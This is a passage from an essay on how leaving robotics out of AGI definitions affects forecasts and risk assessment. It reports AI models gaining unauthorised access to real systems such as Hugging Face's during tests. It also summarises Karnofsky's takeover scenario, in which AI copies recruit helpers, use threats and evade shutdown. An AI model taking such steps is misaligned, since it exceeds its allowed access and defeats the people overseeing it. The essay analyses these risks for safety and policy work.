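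The easier question also has awkward conditions that may make its date later. For example, the system must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is hard to guarantee when the training data includes much of the web, so a system could do research mathematics and still not qualify. If such conditions do delay the first date, the gap between the two dates understates how much harder the second list is.

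The gap has shrunk, though apparently not because capable robots got closer. In August 2025 the median forecasts were April 2027 for weakly general AI, which has the easier list of requirements, and July 2032 for general AI, more than five years apart. By July 2026 the first date had moved 16 months later and the second only three. AI got much better at mathematics and programming in that year, so the delay for weakly general AI probably has more to do with the question's detailed criteria, or with who was forecasting, than with the underlying abilities.

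The four-year difference is also small compared with the uncertainty about either date. In August 2025 the middle half of the forecast for general AI ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Manifold's market on the same criteria has shown an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, and a long tail of late dates makes it later than the median, so the choice of statistic alone can change a forecast by years.

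*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus's definition of general AI as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other AI capabilities, so a system might do remote jobs or help with research well before meeting it. But it doesn't require working on a long project or having a new scientific insight, so a system might also meet it and be unable to do most remote jobs. A purely cognitive definition that required those abilities could be harder to satisfy than one that includes robotics.

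The review also reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting political events, gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the same definition. Metaculus users in August 2025 gave a 25% chance by November 2027. Both questions included the robotics requirement, so it doesn't explain the 20-year difference. Some of the difference is explained by the superforecasters having answered before ChatGPT came out, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

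### Late dates without a robot

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a definition of AGI that excludes physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in "every primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

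The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

These dates look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so the date is roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, or about 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast, which is only approximately right.)

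The median forecast for the definition that doesn't require a robot is 18 years later than for the Metaculus question that does, or about 25 years later using the unconditional estimate. The panel may be more cautious than Metaculus users, but the definition is also far more demanding. A system that beat the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not meet it if it were only average at editing films.

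The forecast date depends heavily on the word "every". Suppose there are 300 non-physical occupations, and in a given year AI has a 99% chance of having mastered each. If those chances were independent, the probability that it had mastered all of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, though it would almost certainly have mastered most of them. The chances aren't actually independent, since one model does many jobs and an improvement in reasoning helps with all of them, so the gap between "all" and "most" would be smaller. Still, replacing "every" with "most" could plausibly bring the date forward by more than removing the model car requirement would.

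Wording had an even stranger effect in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but that date moved to 2116 when the question asked about every *occupation*.

Both questions include physical work, so robotics can't explain the 69 years between them. The forecasts are also in the wrong order. Occupations come later than tasks, even though an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task surgeons do could do nearly all of surgery. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small, such as stitching a wound, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon with responsibilities and patients who trust her. The respondents can't have been reporting one settled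 view of when machines would match people at everything.

| Forecast | Physical work required | Level required | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | None | Four fixed tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One model car | Four harder fixed tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | All of it | Better and cheaper than workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | None | Better than the top tenth in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
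| AI Impacts, every occupation | All of it | Better and cheaper than workers | 2116 |

Differences in who was surveyed, when, and what level of performance was required together affect these dates more than robotics does. The AI Impacts question covers every task, including plumbing and nursing, yet its date is three years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's question, which includes neither. If robotics were the main influence, questions that leave out physical work would have the earlier dates.

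To isolate the effect of leaving out robotics, researchers would have to ask similar groups of people two versions of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute could give half its panel the existing definition and the other half a definition without the words "non-physical". The difference between the medians would be a fair estimate of how much longer the panel expects robots to take.

Keeping the definition fixed also makes it easier to see when people change their minds. FutureSearch tracks researchers who have published two or more precise forecasts using roughly the same definition, which is that AI can do most "purely cognitive labor" better, faster and more cheaply than people. If one of those researchers moves from 2032 to 2029, the change presumably comes from new evidence about AI. A similar change between two surveys with different wording could also come from the wording.

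### Trends measured on software

Many forecasters start from measured trends in what AI can do, and the best-known trend leaves robotics out from the beginning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon". As explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then give the same tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A simple curve of this kind is:

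chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so METR would expect it to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert that long. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too short to test the newest models properly.

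METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but the horizons at any one time differed widely. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

How far a domain lags behind software depends on its current horizon and how fast that horizon grows. If its horizon is *F* times shorter than the one for software, it needs log₂ *F* doublings to reach today's software level. A hundredfold shortfall requires 6.6 doublings, which would take about 2.2 years if the horizon doubled every four months, but nearly seven years if it doubled once a year. A forecaster who assumes that household robots will improve as fast as programming agents, only from further behind, is therefore also making an assumption about how soon capable robots will follow.

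How long a physical task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The measure works fairly well for software, where a bug that takes a programmer eight hours to fix is usually harder than one that takes ten minutes. But a person can plug in a charger in a few seconds, and the best robot model in RoboDojo never managed it, which is another example of Moravec's paradox.

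Driving also requires more reliability than programming, because a programmer can discard a failed attempt and run the agent again, while a passenger cares mainly about the first attempt. Suppose an automated car makes a serious mistake once every ten hours on average, at a constant rate. The chance that it drives for *t* hours without one is e^(−*t*/10). This chance falls to 50% at about seven hours, which is the car's 50% time horizon, but it drops below 99% after about six minutes.

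METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. Even if that holds for physical work, the trend would start from a much lower level, so someone who extrapolated the 50% figure would expect robots to be ready to work near people sooner than they would be.

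### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by welcoming people to "the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it's going to be about this time" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He thought they might also point to this model. Days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived."

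It is not clear which definition Brockman or Huang meant. The Next Web (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans" and that Huang gave no definition. (The Next Web attributes the phrase to OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to economically valuable work.) The phrase doesn't mention bodies or provide a test. One expert told Information Age that "smarter" sounds intuitive "until you try to turn it into something scientifically measurable".

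In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Fortune (2026), but he didn't mention this definition in September. It requires no robot, since the company could sell nothing but software. It requires a result that people could check, though, and the analyst Gil Luria told Fortune that the idea remains "a hypothetical" until somebody builds such a business with an AI model. Huang also has a financial stake in the answer, because Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and sells the chips that OpenAI's models run on.

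The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, responded a week after the launch by comparing Astra with tests proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the premise that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and finds that neither executive had specified one. It relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain.

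The society lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, none of which needs a body. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Several of the tests and fields in its survey would need equipment that a language model doesn't have:

| Test or field in the society's survey | What a system would need to take part |
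|---|---|
| Wozniak's coffee test | A robot and an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Open-world robot control | Robots of several kinds |
| Driving | A car on public roads |
| Robot Scientist | Automated laboratory equipment |
| Nilsson's employment test | A body for many of the jobs |
| Robot student test | A body for some courses, or none by distance learning |
| Atari games | Only a simulated screen and controls |
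| ARC-AGI-3 | Only a computer |

The lack of results for Astra on the physical tests doesn't mean that it would fail them. Astra could operate a Robot Scientist's equipment by sending it instructions, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, and it might direct a suitable robot through the coffee test. But if the definition of general intelligence includes physical competence, there is no basis yet for saying that Astra meets it. The closest evidence is its score of about a third on Wang and colleagues' simulated robot tasks.

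The society also lists ten tasks that Marcus agreed on with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and completing eight of them would count as strong evidence of generality. Marcus had referred to these criteria in his response to Huang. His 2022 list included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, but a system could do all ten of the later tasks at a computer, including following a film's plot and writing long programs without bugs. Marcus, one of the best-known critics of AGI claims, is therefore disputing Huang's claim without requiring physical competence.

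The cognitive evidence is strong but incomplete. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal and rules by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between steps. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels by turning each environment into a compact set of logical rules.

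That is some evidence against LeCun's view that machines lack a world model, at least for small worlds with exact rules that don't depend on physical conditions such as a wet floor. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures one specific part of general intelligence.

Astra scores lower on tests that are closer to ordinary work. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A low score on a hard benchmark doesn't show that Astra is worse than people, who might also do poorly on it. But these scores don't establish that Astra outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every office job, as the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires. Leaving out robotics therefore removes one objection to Brockman's claim but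 doesn't prove it.

It also matters which system has an ability. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof within days of the two statements, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Likewise, driverless taxis carry passengers and π0.5 can stack bowls, but these physical abilities don't support the claim that Astra is an AGI unless Astra can learn them itself.

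## How risk assessments change when robotics is left out

Leaving robotics out of the definition of AGI changes forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and it can also mislead people assessing whether an AI system is dangerous. They might treat the system as safe because it has no body, although a model that can break into a hospital's computers could halt surgery. Or they might make the opposite error and assume that a cognitively general system would have physical abilities too, although a system that can design a power station can't necessarily keep one running.

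Which error matters more depends on the harm. Stealing data takes no physical work, but replacing everyone who maintains the electricity grid takes a lot.

### Thresholds in the companies' frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists the abilities that would require stronger safeguards for a model. These thresholds are for particular dangers rather than for AGI.

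OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets a High and a Critical level for each. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers similar dangers but divides them differently.

| Area | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
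| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process through connected equipment |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training |
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, new weapons | Stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists |
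| Cybersecurity | OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit flaws that matter in practice |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI, Critical | Do this against many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good research engineer would |
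| AI research | OpenAI, Critical | Do research better than people, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress |
| Sabotage | Anthropic | Use a trusted position to make a later catastrophe more likely |

A system could reach every one of these thresholds without a robot. The closest to an exception is the second of two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology, in which the model works through connected equipment with no human intervention. Even then, the equipment needn't include robotic hands. GPT-5 ran its protein experiments at Ginkgo by sending designs to ordinary laboratory machines.

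Anthropic's policy lists robotics, energy, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. This covers a model's ability to invent better robots, but not its ability to control them. Of the four fields, Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research.

Google has changed the risk areas in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) several times, but none of them depends on controlling a body. The 2024 version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In September 2025 the company added harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to models that might resist being shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The April 2026 version merged the areas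 for misaligned models and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Organising the frameworks around kinds of harm is reasonable, because nobody then has to decide whether making coffee requires intelligence. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A robot that fails to plug in a charger is far from that threshold. The weakness is that the list of tracked abilities reflects what models could do when the company wrote it. OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

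### Where the laws put robots

Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Neither law relies on a definition of AGI. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither definition requires a model to perform physical tasks or excludes models that do.

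Today's robot models fall below the regulatory thresholds for computing power. π0.5 took about 6.1 × 10²² operations to train, roughly 160 times less than the EU threshold for systemic risk and 1,600 times less than the Californian one. It probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model in the EU either. The European Commission suggested in its 2025 guidelines that a general-purpose model will usually have taken more than 10²³ operations to train and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. π0.5 took fewer operations than that, and its main output is movement.

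SB 53 still covers a large language model when somebody connects it to a robot. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a frontier model, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder or assault if a person did it. An attack by a robot under the model's control would qualify if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But many robots use a large model to plan and a small one to move, and the law would cover only the large one.

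Robots mostly fall under product safety law. A humanoid sold in the EU has to meet the rules for machinery, and the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treated AI as high-risk when it served as a safety component of a machine that needed outside certification. A general model that could learn to control any machine would be relevant both to these rules and to the separate rules for general models, but neither set requires developers to test for that ability directly.

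### Harm without hands

AI agents have already gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests.

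These intrusions were far less serious than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They also happened during tests, and The Free Press Journal notes that models are particularly able to carry out such attacks when developers lower the safeguards. Still, the intrusions show that a program without a body can get out of its test environment.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, and in September it confirmed that the model had reached that level. A definition of AGI that included physical competence might well exclude Astra, given its results with simulated robots, but that would be no reason to relax its safeguards.

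### A trial in which people supplied the hands

Some harms require physical work, and a model without a body would need people to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI advice makes such people more capable.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

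The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

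The group with AI did slightly better on other measures. At keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, which they chose to do after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

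The trial only partly supports the conclusion that a lack of manual skill held participants back. More than half of each group completed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. On another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, an error of knowledge that a better model might not make. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of the work was easier to learn by watching someone do it. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

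Most of the models in the trial came out in the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is good evidence that the models' high scores on biology tests didn't make novices who used them reliably competent in a laboratory in 2025, but it is weak evidence about what people could do with the models of late 2026.

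### Karnofsky's argument

An AI system's lack of a body matters most to the argument when the risk is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop the system. Holden Karnofsky, who defined transformative AI, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could defeat humanity even if it could do only what a person can do remotely. He asked whether AI systems would succeed if they tried, and set aside whether they would want to.

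His argument starts with numbers. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money and rent more computers. They could recruit human helpers with persuasion, threats or promises, and the helpers could own property where the servers were safe from being switched off. The copies would already have access to many machines, because companies and armies would have connected AI to them for ordinary reasons.

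Persuasion is central to this route. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it deals with persuasion outside that framework, whereas Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI does list harmful manipulation as a risk in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the laws.

Karnofsky asks people who doubt that anything without a body could be so dangerous to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The analogy shows how much damage is possible at a distance, but it also assumes that the attackers can support themselves, which critics dispute in the case of AI. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, while the AI systems would depend on electricity, chips and repairs supplied by the people they were attacking.

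Human helpers could keep a hidden data centre running for a while. Replacing its chips would be much harder, because that takes specialised factories, rare skills and suppliers in many countries. On this view, AI systems could do enormous harm but would still need people until robots had replaced them.

### When AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, turned this dependence into a milestone that people can forecast. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she asks when AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply at first, and later to mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings. Because those robots must already be in place, a clever model in a world with few robots would not meet the milestone.

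She thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considers that far too early. The table compares the positions of Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

| | Ajeya Cotra | Timothy B. Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Date | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years |
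| What mainly holds robots back | Control software | Hands, reliability and the cost of repairs |
| People still needed when most of the work is automated | Perhaps only thousands | Probably millions or more |
| What would suggest an early date | Better robot hands, rising production and more automation of the AI supply chain | A rapid increase in cheap, durable humanoids |
| What would suggest a late date | No progress in general-purpose robots | Progress in other robots but few humanoids |

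Lee bases his forecast partly on how slowly simpler machines have spread. He visited a company with sidewalk delivery robots that seemed to work well, and six years later the company had grown but the robots still weren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion useful robots, which is roughly how long it would take if the number doubled every year. He also sees a 10–20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives.

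Delivery robots may be a poor guide, since delivering lunches earns little profit. AI chip makers can't keep up with demand, so they have much stronger reasons to automate. Lee replies that the limit on a chip factory may be unwritten knowledge, such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing, rather than workers. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects AI to acquire this knowledge either in training, because automating the work is profitable, or by experiment.

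In a later essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into three stages. AI is "adequate" in a field when it could make at least some progress without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up. She expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power stations, to go through the same stages only after that.

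A purely cognitive definition would mislead people most about AI's physical power during the period between those two sequences. AI could then be doing research better than any human team while people still ran the electricity supply.

### How much protection dependence gives

An AI system that wanted to survive would have a reason not to kill everyone before it was self-sufficient. But Cotra accepts that AI could take control of the world while people still did the physical work. Kings depended on peasants for food, but this rarely gave the peasants much power. Lee thinks an AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything those people did, though he doubts people would accept it.

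AI's dependence on human workers also protects people less as the number of workers it needs falls. Cotra guesses that AI currently relies on tens of millions of people. If it relied on only a few thousand, coercing or recruiting those few would be enough to keep it running. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track that number over time. Nobody has done so, and without that data it is hard to resolve her disagreement with Lee about the last few per cent of the work.

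AI's dependence on people for physical work also doesn't protect against a system whose goals don't require its own survival. A terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would not need it to run a chip factory afterwards.

The two sides expect different warning signs. Robots, mines and factories are hard to hide, so people would probably see physical self-sufficiency coming years ahead. Copying software and recruiting helpers would be much less visible. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents first but doubts they would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can quickly go from quiet to open fighting once they think they can win.

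The breaches of 2026 are a small test of how people respond to such incidents. By mid-August OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring and paused one kind of training for two weeks, according to The Free Press Journal. It was still holding back its largest planned training run and many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity. This was a substantial response by one company, but it was partly a reaction to Astra's abilities. People had also noticed the intrusion, and a system trying to avoid attention would be a harder test.

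### Robots, weapons and missing tests

Some physical risks, such as a walking robot falling on someone, don't depend on general intelligence. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so its fall releases 16 times the energy. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a fixed factory arm safe, but it may make a balancing humanoid fall over.

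Frameworks built around catastrophes can miss such injuries because they happen one at a time. Suppose that one robot in 10,000 seriously injures somebody each year. That would mean four injuries a year with today's stock of about 40,000 humanoids and 100,000 with a billion robots, though no single accident would come near OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Shared software could also cause many accidents at once, because a faulty update sent to a million robots might lead them all to make the same mistake.

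Risk assessments also have a gap around weapons. A drone that can find and attack a target needs neither broad reasoning nor dexterity, so it wouldn't count as AGI under a cognitive or a physical definition. The companies' thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological threats as a research category. Conventional weapons appear only in Anthropic's list of fields where automated research could be dangerous. Gubrud's early definition of AGI came from worry about an arms race, but an assessor who waited for AGI today could overlook such weapons. The assessor also has to ask which machines a model can access.

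A general model may also develop physical skill without being trained for it, as Astra's partial success in Wang and colleagues' exam suggests. Companies could run a similar exam on each new model before release, using unfamiliar robot bodies and a simulation that keeps moving while the model thinks. They could also check whether the model stops the robot when a person steps in front of it, and whether it refuses an instruction to hurt that person. Regulators could treat a sharp rise in scores as a warning that a model otherwise assessed only on computer tasks was becoming able to act in the physical world.
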